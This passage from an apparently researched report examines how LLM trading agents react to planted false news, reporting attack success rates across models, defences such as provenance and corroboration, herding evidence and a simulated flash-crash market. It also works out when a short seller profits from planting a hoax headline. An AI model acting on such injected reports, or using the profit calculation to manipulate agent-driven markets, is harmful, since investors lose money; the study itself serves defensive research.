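In Wang and Saxena's tests on five stocks, a more capable model resisted some kinds of false news but not others. The average success rate of five strong attacks fell from 65% with GPT-4o-mini to 44% with the larger GPT-4o. Invented indicators and invented agreement between sources no longer misled GPT-4o, probably because they conflicted with real data in its prompt. False reports of specific events, which conflicted with nothing in the prompt, still changed 93% of its decisions.

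GPT-5, a reasoning model, averaged 45%. The false arrest and resignation reports did not change its decisions on two stocks where it had planned to hold, but a sensible agent with no shares would also hold after a true report. On the other three stocks, they changed 33% to 100% of its decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when false news followed the genuine news under the adversarial label. When the same items came before the genuine news as ordinary headlines, it changed 46% of its decisions. The label and the position changed together, so either could explain the difference. Either way, a test that labels false news as adversarial can make a model look safer than it would be in use.

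The FARSIGHT study fills the gap left by the benchmark by testing agents that own shares, and it uses newer models. Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt gave the model 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or ExxonMobil and asked for a single order. The prompts varied the recent price change, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and whether the position was new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half of the prompts also included a headline about an SEC investigation into accounting irregularities at the company. Each model answered 324 prompts.

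The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex press release, the AP tweet, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly. They replaced "Emulex" with the name of a stock from the test, and "Barack Obama" with "the President".

| False report | Luna sells | DeepSeek sells | Gemini sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
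| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When agents sold after the investigation headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. In the earlier benchmark, a rumour of an SEC investigation changed only 29% of decisions. The studies used different models and prompts, but much of the gap may be because the newer agents had shares to sell. The investigation headline also named no source, so a false report can work without one.

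Luna's responses to the AP tweet and the Pentagon report are the most encouraging result in either study. It chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of those it wrote that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex press release, a false corporate announcement. The test also gave Luna no way to seek confirmation and included no true report for comparison. If the White House had really been attacked, holding until the report was confirmed might have lost money.

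Gemini appeared to resist one hoax because it had memorized the event. When the fake AP tweet from 2013 kept Obama's name, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and 98 of the 116 answers in which it didn't sell mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, the sell rate rose to 96%. Tests based on famous hoaxes can overstate how well a model judges news, because a real attacker would write a new hoax.

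### Checking where a report came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it reached the agent. An agent that records provenance can ignore anonymous posts and act only on news from named publishers. This would stop the attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* if his only outlet was an unknown account. But the four hoaxes arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a commercial press-release service. Wang and Saxena conclude that checking the source label alone would probably not have caught any of them.

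A stronger version of the check requires proof that the company issued the statement, such as a filing in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Jakob's email to Internet Wire would have failed it. The check still proves only who made the statement, not whether it is true, since a company can lie in its own filings.

When the news is true, how much an agent loses by waiting for a company filing depends on the kind of news. Earnings results usually come with a filing, so the agent loses little time. After a chief executive resigns, an American company generally has four business days to file, and the price will have moved long before then. A newspaper's investigation of fraud may never appear in a company filing, in which case an agent that waited for one would never act on the news.

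### A second source that may be a copy

Source corroboration requires a second, independent source before the agent acts, but independence is hard to establish. By the time Emulex's price collapsed, several news organisations had republished the false release, so software that counted publishers would have found plenty of confirmation, all of it originating from one email. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000), published that evening, traces the story back to its first distribution through Internet Wire. An agent would have to do the same within minutes.

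A simple calculation shows how much copying weakens the check. Let e be the chance that an outlet publishes a false story by its own mistake, and let c be the chance that a second outlet copies the first without checking. The chance that both carry the story is

e × [c + (1 − c) × e]

If each outlet's error rate e is 1% and the outlets never copy each other, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the second outlet copies the first half the time, both are wrong about once in 200. Checking the second outlet then reveals only about half of the first outlet's errors, compared with 99% without copying. These values are illustrative, but outlets are most likely to copy widely shared stories.

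The AP hoax shows that a second source is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first. The false tweet also appeared on the Bloomberg terminal, a data service many professional traders use, because Bloomberg had begun to include tweets. An agent that compared X with Bloomberg would have counted one tweet twice. But according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013), the story never appeared on AP's own news wire. The wire would normally have reported an attack on the White House almost at once, so the story's absence there was strong evidence of a hoax.

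Good corroboration therefore depends on knowing who could have first-hand knowledge of an event and whether they have reported it, not on how many accounts quote the same post. For the false report of an arrest at the shoe manufacturer, those sources might be the police, a court or the company.

Wang and Saxena assume that no second source confirms the fake headline, so requiring corroboration stops agents in their simulated market from acting on it. The same rule can make agents react too late to true news, because an exclusive story has only one source at first and the second may appear after most of the price change. An attacker could also exploit the rule by discrediting or delaying the second source for a true report, so that agents keep shares they should sell.

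### Committees of analysts

Committees might help if the other analysts cast doubt on a false story. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compares three committee arrangements against a single agent. The comparison covers eight stocks and uses one template for each of the five techniques.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Line: news analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
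| Star: three analysts report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader | 9% |
| Debate: three analysts exchange views twice, then a trader decides | 74% |

Wang and Saxena scored all of these against the single agent's normal decision. Against each committee's own normal decision, the rates are 31% for the line, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate. Wang and Saxena suggest that the exchange of views in the debate creates an apparent consensus around the false story. The star does better because its aggregator compares the analysts' reports and gives the trader a more hedged summary. The false story still appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run of all three arrangements.

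The star's 9% is the best result for any defence the study measured, but it may reflect general caution more than an ability to detect false news. The star's three analysts read the same feed, so none of them had any evidence about whether the story was true. A trader that ignores a hedged report of a made-up arrest would presumably ignore a hedged report of a real one. Wang and Saxena report almost no false alarms for the star, but they measured these on ordinary feeds with no injected news, where it chose to trade on only one stock in eight. They did not test it on genuine reports as important as the false ones, where excessive caution would be costly.

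In the FARSIGHT study, Wang and Saxena gave DeepSeek and Luna a prompt written as if analysts had summarised the market and a risk manager had urged protecting capital. After a false report of an investigation, a resignation or a lowered forecast, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. This was one prompt imitating a committee, so it does not refute the star's result, but it suggests that adding roles offers little protection if the trader still receives the false story as plain fact. In the experiments by Sua and colleagues, described earlier, the committee helped when some analysts had clean data of their own.

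### Waiting, and selling in part

Waiting may be the easiest defence to build. The false AP tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 p.m. that its account had been hacked. An agent that waited five minutes and then checked for a correction would have avoided the episode.

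The same rule would have failed with Emulex, because a delay helps only if someone exposes the hoax before the delay ends. An agent that read the release at 9:30 would have found no correction at 9:35. One that reacted to the 10:13 headline would have finished waiting at 10:18, while the stock was collapsing, and probably sold at a worse price than if it had acted immediately.

Whether to wait depends on the price on offer and the chance that the report is true. Suppose the shoe manufacturer's shares have dropped from $50 to $46 on the report of an arrest. If the report is true, they will fall to $40, so selling now saves $6 a share. If it is false, they will return to $50, so selling now costs $4. With p as the probability that the report is true, selling is better on average when

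6p > 4(1 − p)

which means when p is above 40%. An owner who always waits for certainty would lose money on average if most such reports were true. An owner who always sells would lose money if attackers forged more than 60% of them. The further the price has already fallen, the more confident the agent needs to be before it sells, because less of the fall remains to be avoided and the loss from a hoax is larger.

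Wang and Saxena propose linking the size of a trade to the strength of the evidence, so that no single unconfirmed report can change more than a set fraction of the portfolio. If the agent may sell only 25 of its 100 shares before confirmation, a hoax costs the owner $100 instead of $400, but a true report saves her $150 instead of $600, assuming the price reaches $40 before confirmation arrives. The rule doesn't help the agent tell true reports from false ones, and it reduces the benefit of true news by the same proportion as the harm from false news. But software can apply it immediately, without knowing whether the chief executive has been arrested.

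## Reflexivity, or how agents move the prices they read

Reflexivity is a loop in which traders' actions change the prices on which they base their next actions. For example, an agent that sells on a false report lowers the price, and other agents then read the lower price as news about the company. The investor George Soros popularised the term in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In his account, people in a market try to understand their situation but also change it by acting on their beliefs, so prices never simply reflect facts independent of the traders.

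Soros also argued that prices can change the underlying facts. If a false report halved the shoe manufacturer's share price, a nervous bank might refuse to renew the company's loan, leaving it in real trouble. The main market simulations with LLM agents hold the asset's true value fixed, so they cover only the loop between trades and prices.

### Why agents sell at the same time

A wave of selling looks much the same on a price chart whatever caused it, but different causes need different remedies. Herding loosely means that traders act alike, but economists often define it more narrowly. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define it as disregarding private information to follow the market. If a hundred agents sell the shoe manufacturer's shares because they all read the same report of an arrest, they act alike without following one another. An older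 term for this is "spurious herding".

An information cascade begins when traders copy those who acted before them. Suppose a few agents sell. The next agent has mildly good news about the company but assumes the sellers know something worse, so it sells too. Its sale contains no new information, but the agent after it sees the sale as further evidence of bad news.

In a liquidity spiral, losses force investors to sell. If a customer has bought shares with borrowed money and the price falls, her broker may sell the shares to protect the loan. That sale lowers the price further and can force the next borrower to sell, even if nobody has changed their mind about the company.

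Cascades and spirals are both reflexive, because each sale gives someone else a reason to sell. Spurious herding can occur without this feedback, when agents react to a common source. Requiring a second source would stop agents from selling on the arrest report but would not stop a spiral.

None of this requires a compromised agent. In a spiral, for example, every agent and broker can be working as designed with accurate prices.

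### The flash crash of 2010

Automated traders produced a loop of this kind in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly fell by about 9%. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, traces the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

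High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster, so it was reacting partly to activity its own sales had set off. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same seller had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

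In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined trading records from the same futures market and found that the high-frequency traders did not set off the crash. These traders managed their holdings much as they did on calmer days, so they did not absorb the unusually large sales.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller whose orders were a small share of the day's volume. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, which made the selling pressure look greater than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but it remains uncertain how much his orders contributed to the crash. The dispute also affects how to interpret Wang and Saxena's simulations, because they model their largest shock on a single big seller.

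### Evidence that LLM agents act alike

Published trading agents tend to use the same models and inputs. Of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena rated, ten use plain GPT-4 and 14 take news as an input. The released code has since moved to newer models, and TradingAgents, the most popular design, now uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by default. Even in software that supports many models, a default can lead users to run the same one, because some never change it. But a count of research papers doesn't show which models real investors use, and Robinhood's customers can bring any agent they like.

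Switching to another company's model may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-choice question would match only a third of the time. The questions did not involve trading decisions, so the result does not show how often the models would trade alike.

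A study of prediction markets that Wang and Saxena cite comes closer to trading. It found that ten LLM forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what this implies. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten forecasters to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand forecasters would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. A market full of such agents may look as if it contains many opinions when it has little more than one.

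Wang and Saxena also describe two studies of simulated trading. In a stress test by Apte, shared prompts made LLM trading agents concentrate on the same actions. Ross and colleagues found that LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and that more capable models acted more alike. If that last result holds generally, better models could improve individual decisions while making behavior across the market less varied.

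*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) builds a simulated stock market in which each agent gets its strategy from a short instruction. One type of agent is told only that it is a momentum trader who follows price trends. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money, and whether a bubble formed depended on the mix of agents. Lopez-Lira reports that prompts can lead to correlated trading and unstable markets, and he raises shared underlying models as another possible cause. The simulated market allowed neither borrowing nor short selling, so it could not produce a liquidity spiral.

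Rumours can have a similar effect when agents talk to one another. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes TwinMarket, a simulation that combines a stock market with a social network. Its agents reproduced booms, busts and crashes, and the spread of rumours could change sentiment across the whole market.

### Evidence that LLMs herd less than people

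The best evidence against the herding worry comes from a study that Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, first released in 2025. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with LLMs.

The participants traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each could see the earlier trades and a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee averaged the results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

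In one version of the experiment, following the private signal is always the best choice. The models did so for both possible signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of the signal in 9% of decisions, always against the crowd, compared with 19% for the professionals. In another version, where following the crowd sometimes pays, the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs in 51%.

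This independence was partly a mistake. In the second version, the person who sets the price knows there is only a 15% chance of any news, so he treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. In one round, four purchases and one sale raised the price from 50 to only about 62. A trader with a private signal knows there has been news, so for her the same trades are strong evidence that the asset is valuable. Even with a bad signal, she should value it at about 83 and buy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 after a bad signal and chose to sell.

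The models herded in 47% of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt when herding would be profitable. The researchers then simulated a market of such agents over 100 trades. In at least three-quarters of the runs, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst run it was wrong by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because a misleading signal had started a cascade. Owners will presumably tell their agents to maximise profit, so this result may be relevant to real products. But unlike the researchers, owners can't tell an agent exactly when copying others will be profitable.

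Another test shows that copies of one model can all make the same mistake. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models behaved much as before. When the researchers reversed the colours, a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of these errors and got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no correct trades would have offset the error.

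*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) also found that LLMs were steadier than people. The LLMs traded an asset with a known fundamental value, in an experimental setup that is known for producing bubbles among human participants. Their markets did not reliably produce large bubbles, but their strategies also varied less than people's, which is reassuring only while the common strategy is a good one. *Machine Spirits* (2026), however, concludes that markets of LLM agents can behave in many different ways, so it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

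The two sets of evidence are easier to reconcile if herding, in which agents copy each other, is distinguished from a common response to the same signal. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own signal and deliberately did not study what happens when everyone uses the same model. Agents that subscribe to the same news feed share a signal, so even an agent that ignores the crowd and trusts its own information will sell alongside the others if they have all read the same false headline.

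Using more varied models would make agents less likely to respond in the same way, but it may not prevent herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that different models can still follow the same crowd, and that whether agents act independently depends on what they can see of one another.

### How the simulated market works

Wang and Saxena used their headline tests on three recent models to set the behaviour of hundreds of simulated agents. The market has a single asset with a true value of $100, and each run covers one hour in steps of one second. In each step,

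price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the price impact. It starts at $0.0004 per share, so net sales of 1,000 shares lower the price by 40 cents. When the price has been volatile over the previous minute, λ can rise to five times its starting value. This imitates 2010, when trades moved the price more as volatility rose.

Value traders pull the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100, and selling at the same rate when it is above. Each LLM agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the delay Wang and Saxena measured in TradingAgents. The agents decide at staggered times, and an agent that sells does so with a single order for its whole position.

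Each agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured in those tests. All three models usually sold when given the headline, but they reacted differently to prices alone. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

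Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- a false headline that reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15, and lowers the price by only 0.1% if there are no agents
- a sell program, with no attacker, that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes and by itself lowers the price by 2.6%
- an outside crash, in which a larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes and by itself lowers the price by 9.2%

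Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall to at least 5% below the true value, and a severe one as a fall to at least 10% below it. They ran most settings 50 times.

### Checking the size of the fall

A simple balance explains most of these numbers. The price stops falling when the value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them. If others sell s shares a second, the price settles below $100 by

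d = s / 80

dollars. The sell program sells 120,000 shares in 600 seconds, or 200 a second, so the price should settle $2.50 below $100. The reported 2.6% is close, and random noise probably accounts for the rest, since it is the deepest point of the fall. The outside crash involves 733 shares a second, which gives $9.17, almost exactly the reported 9.2%.

Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares between them. If they all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price should settle about $6 below $100. This is more than twice the fall caused by selling the same number of shares more slowly, because the value traders have less time to buy them. But Wang and Saxena report an average deepest fall of about 9.6%, well beyond the 6% estimated here.

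This is probably because the agents' orders arrive in clusters, though this is only an inference. An order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. If several arrive within a few seconds, they can push the price far below its average level before the value traders respond.

Two of Wang and Saxena's other tests fit this explanation. Two hundred agents should lower the price by only about $3 on average, yet they caused a flash crash in 93% of runs in one set of tests. When the researchers kept λ from rising with volatility, the rate fell to zero. They also made the market two, five and ten times as deep, so that each order moved the price less, and raised the number of agents in proportion. The equivalent of 200 agents then caused a crash in at most 24% of runs. Wang and Saxena attribute the lower rate to the larger population spreading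 its orders more evenly.

### Crashes after a false headline

The false headline was much more likely to cause a flash crash when more agents were trading. With DeepSeek's decisions, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed near $100 for four minutes while the agents processed the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. On average, the owners of 400 agents ended the hour 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares.

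These crashes come mostly from agents responding in the same way, rather than from a reflexive loop in which falling prices trigger more selling. DeepSeek sells when a fall puts it at a loss, while Luna does not react to price changes alone, yet the deepest fall averaged about 9.6% with either model. The loop therefore seems to have added little, perhaps because most agents had already decided to sell.

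Wang and Saxena also checked whether fixed probabilities were a fair substitute for live decisions. For the ten minutes after the headline, they called Luna separately for each agent and gave it the current simulated price, which reflected earlier sales. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with fixed probabilities.

### Falls that agents make worse

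The loop is easier to see when there is no headline. Suppose agents respond to a falling price by selling b shares a second for every dollar of the fall. The value traders must now absorb those sales as well, so the balance becomes

d = s / (80 − b)

The sell program, at 200 shares a second, lowers the price by $2.50 if b is zero, $5 if b is 40, and $10 if b is 60. As b approaches 80, the agents' sales cancel the value traders' purchases, and the price keeps falling until the agents run out of shares. The simulated agents do not follow such a simple rule, but the formula shows why a small change in behaviour can change the price a lot.

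The simulation shows how much depends on the model. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents and no safeguards.

| Model behind the agents | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

DeepSeek's agents nearly doubled the size of the outside crash, although nobody had deceived them. They sold 66% of their owners' shares at least 5% below the true value, and the owners ended 6.9% behind an investor who made no trades. Luna's agents did not enlarge either price shock.

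The result for Gemini is much less certain than it appears in the table. Each probability comes from only nine answers, and Gemini rarely sold on price alone, so one or two different answers could change the outcome. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a flash crash in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs. DeepSeek's effect on the outside crash was more stable, with falls of 15.8% to 18.1%.

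A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Luna's agents were harmless in the price shocks when they used the original prompt. Wang and Saxena then gave them five investor profiles, including a momentum trader. With this mix, 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash to 12.7% and turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run. A broker that tested only the underlying model would miss this, because customers write their own instructions.

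The outside crash deepened to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240. The faster agents could sell earlier in the fall, when the value traders were still absorbing the first sales.

Agents can also overreact to true news. In another test, the asset's real value fell by 8%, to $92. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, to roughly $82 or $83. Although the agents were right that the asset was worth less, their owners still ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares.

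### How far the simulation applies to real markets

Wang and Saxena varied the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how often the false headline caused a flash crash with DeepSeek's agents.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
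| Five investor profiles instead of one | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The last row shows the most important limit on the result, because real agents don't run on a shared schedule. When their decisions are spread out, 400 agents usually fail to cause a crash, although 600 still caused one in 97% of runs. But some owners may set their agents to run when the market opens or when a news alert arrives. Their orders would then arrive closer together, and even the simulation's shared cycle might understate the risk of a crash.

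The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the size of the market. Wang and Saxena describe their simulated market as roughly like that of a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. They note that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026, but the comparison holds only if all of those agents trade the same stock and make decisions like those of a single model. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock. Finder's figures imply that Robinhood's agent customers had traded about $8,000 each in total, so typical positions are probably much smaller and a crash would probably need more accounts.

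Small shocks were harder to amplify in a deeper market. With twice as many value traders, the sell program lowered the price by 1.3% on its own and by 2.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents, far short of a flash crash.

The value traders are also much simpler than real ones. They know the asset is worth $100, never run out of money and keep buying however far the price falls. Real investors who saw the false headline would not know whether the company was still worth $100, and some would wait or sell, so the simulation may understate the danger. But it also leaves out other buyers, such as short sellers who buy shares back after a fall, and so may overstate the danger.

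The simulation has only one asset, so it also cannot show whether selling would spread to other stocks. An agent that loses money on the shoe manufacturer might sell its other holdings to reduce risk, and agents that read those prices might respond in turn. But an agent that holds 20 stocks would have less of each to sell.

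## Zero-sum trading and the adversary who profits

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents sold shares because of a false headline, and their owners ended the hour 5.2% worse off than if they had kept the shares. In a real market, the buyers of those shares would have gained what the owners lost. Trading is zero-sum in this sense, so other people can profit from an agent's mistakes.

### What adds up to zero

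Everyone in a rising market can make money, so the gains and losses do not cancel in dollars. They cancel only against a common benchmark. Take a fixed set of shares over one period. If investor i starts with w_i dollars of these shares and earns the return r_i, the market's return r_m is the average of all the r_i, weighted by the money invested. It follows that

Σ w_i (r_i − r_m) = 0

Anyone who beats the market therefore does so at the expense of someone who trails it. After paying brokers and exchanges, investors as a group trail the market.

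In the best-known version of this argument, the economist William Sharpe concluded in 1991 that the average actively managed dollar must earn the same as the average passively managed dollar before costs, and less after them. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, accepts this for a fixed set of shares over a single period, but points out that real markets change as companies issue and buy back shares. Even an investor who only wants to hold the whole market must therefore sometimes trade, perhaps at worse prices than others get. Active traders as a group can then beat passive investors before fees, though their gain still comes from whoever got the worse price.

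The benchmark can also be the asset's true value, as in *The Winners and Losers of the Zero-Sum Game*. If the shoe manufacturer's shares are worth $50 and an agent sells 100 of them at $46, the agent's owner loses $400 and the buyer gains $400. Wang and Saxena set the true value at $100 in their market, so these gains and losses can be calculated exactly. In a real market, people may learn the true value only much later or never.

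Markets still create value. A wheat farmer who sells futures before the harvest may give up a little money on average, but a fall in the wheat price can no longer ruin him. The trader on the other side is paid for taking a risk he is better able to bear. Both are better off, although their gains and losses on the contract cancel. Prices also help direct investment. Pedersen imagines a market in which nobody researches companies. Almost any company could sell shares at any price, until bankruptcies drove investors away and even good companies could not raise money.

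Traders who seek only profit cannot profit as a group from trading with each other, according to CFA Institute's *Trading and Electronic Markets*. They need counterparties who trade for other reasons, such as the farmer, who trades for protection against risk. An LLM agent whose only task is to beat the market doesn't give its owner that protection. If it also has no better information or judgement than other traders, its owner bears the same cost as the farmer but remains exposed to risk.

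### Losing to someone who knows more

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) explains how better-informed traders take money from everyone else, even without trading with them directly. In its model, a dealer quotes a price at which he will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which he will sell (the ask), but he cannot tell which customers know something he does not.

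Suppose the shoe manufacturer's shares will be worth either $60 or $40 after tomorrow's results, with equal probability. A fraction ρ of traders already know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. A purchase is then mildly good news, because it raises the probability of $60 from one half to (1 + ρ)/2. To break even, the dealer must charge

ask = 40 + 20 × (1 + ρ)/2 = 50 + 10ρ

By the same reasoning, the dealer's bid is 50 − 10ρ. If 10% of traders are informed, he sells at $51 and buys at $49. Among 100 traders who each trade one share, the ten informed ones gain $9 each and the other 90 lose $1 each. The gains and losses both total $90, so the dealer breaks even. If 20% of traders are informed, each uninformed trader loses $2.

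The dealer therefore recovers from uninformed traders what he loses to informed ones. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older version of this idea, that a dealer survives only if he gains more from people who trade because they need cash than he loses to people with information. An LLM agent that reads public news minutes after faster machines have traded on it is closer to the uninformed group, however well it explains its decision.

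Predictability is a separate weakness, and it does not always cost the trader money. If the dealer knew that an order contained no information, he could fill it at $50 without expecting a loss. American trading firms pay brokers for retail customers' orders partly for this reason. Predictability costs the trader money when someone else can trade before the order arrives or can trigger the order.

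### When a hoax pays

Whether a short seller would find it worthwhile to plant the headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market depends on

profit = N × f − c − m − e

where N is the number of shares he has sold short and f is the part of the fall he captures on each. The other terms are his trading costs c, the cost m of moving the price against himself, and the penalties e he can expect on average.

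Suppose he sells 12,000 shares short over ten minutes, then posts the headline. He buys the shares back during the four minutes when the 400 agents are selling. In one such run the price fell to about $91, but he cannot know when it will reach its lowest point, so assume the price averages $95 while he buys, not counting the effect of his own purchases.

In this market, the price falls by about a dollar for every 80 shares a second of net selling. The adversary sells 20 shares a second, which costs him about 25 cents a share, and buys back 50 a second, which costs him about 63 cents a share.

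| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall captured, $5 on each of 12,000 shares | $60,000 |
| Own price impact, 87.5 cents a share | −$10,500 |
| Borrowing and trading costs, assumed to be 5 cents a share | −$600 |
| Profit before penalties | $48,900 |

If being caught would cost the attacker the equivalent of $1 million in fines, repayments and prison time, the attack is profitable on average only when his chance of being caught is below 4.9%. The hoax may also fail and lose him up to $11,100, so even without penalties it has to work almost one time in five to break even.

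A bigger position would not help him much, because the thin trading that makes a stock easy to crash also makes it hard to build a large position in it. His price impact per share grows with the size of his position, so his total impact cost grows with its square. On these assumptions, his profit peaks at about $84,000 at roughly 34,000 shares and then declines.

The agents lose far more than the attacker gains. The 400 agents hold 300 shares each at $100, or $12 million in total, so a 5.2% loss is about $624,000. Since the asset's true value has not changed, this money passes to those who traded against the agents. The simulation does not record who they were, but an attacker with 12,000 shares would keep only about 8% of the money. Most would go to investors who bought cheap shares but had no part in the hoax. With 800 agents, Wang and Saxena report a loss of 10.5%, or about $2.5 million.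 Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the loss because they sell more shares at lower prices.

The Emulex hoax was similarly lopsided. Mark Jakob made about $241,000 from it, while other investors lost millions.

An attacker could instead try to start the fall with his own trades in a thin market, as Wang and Saxena warn. Their results suggest that he would often lose money. The program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by about $2.60, and 400 DeepSeek agents add about $4.10 to the fall. If a short seller ran this program and bought the shares back over another ten minutes, his own price impact would cost him about $2.50 a share on the sale and again on the purchase. This total of about $5 a share is more than the $4.10 he could gain, even if the agents' selling held the price down the whole time.

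The plan looks more profitable against faster agents. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell 24.2% after the same program. An attacker who bought back near the bottom could then cover the cost of his price impact several times over.

### The intruder, the liar and the rival

An intruder breaks into the agent and changes its orders, prompts or records. A liar gives the agent false news or other false signals without tampering with its software. A rival works out how the agent behaves and lawfully trades against it. For example, he might learn that many agents buy the shoe manufacturer's shares at 9:35 after good results, and buy some himself at 9:31.

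A rival can cheaply learn an agent's habits if its software is public. He can download TradingAgents, keep its default model and run it on the morning's headlines. His copy may decide differently from other copies, but he only has to predict their decisions correctly often enough to cover his costs. Wang and Saxena needed only 324 answers from each model for their headline tests.

It is debatable whether the rival is a security problem. Index funds, which hold the shares in a published index, have the same weakness. When a stock joins the index, the funds must buy it, and Pedersen describes how active investors buy it first and sell it to them at a higher price. Few people would call this an attack on the funds. Their customers accept the cost in return for low fees, and traders would have little reason to do research if nobody could profit from predicting others.

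An agent's owner loses the same amount whether her opponent is an honest rival or a manipulator. The manipulator also needs the rival's knowledge, since a short seller would not post a false headline unless he expected agents to sell on it. Mao and colleagues include market manipulation among their five kinds of threat, which covers the manipulator but not a rival who trades honestly on a good forecast.

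An agent's trading loss is best treated as a security breach when the opponent deceived someone or used information he had no right to. Otherwise, the loss comes from a weak trading strategy, and calling it a breach would make every skilled trader an attacker. A security analyst should still measure how predictable the agent is, because that affects how much a deceptive opponent can earn.

### Trading around an agent's order

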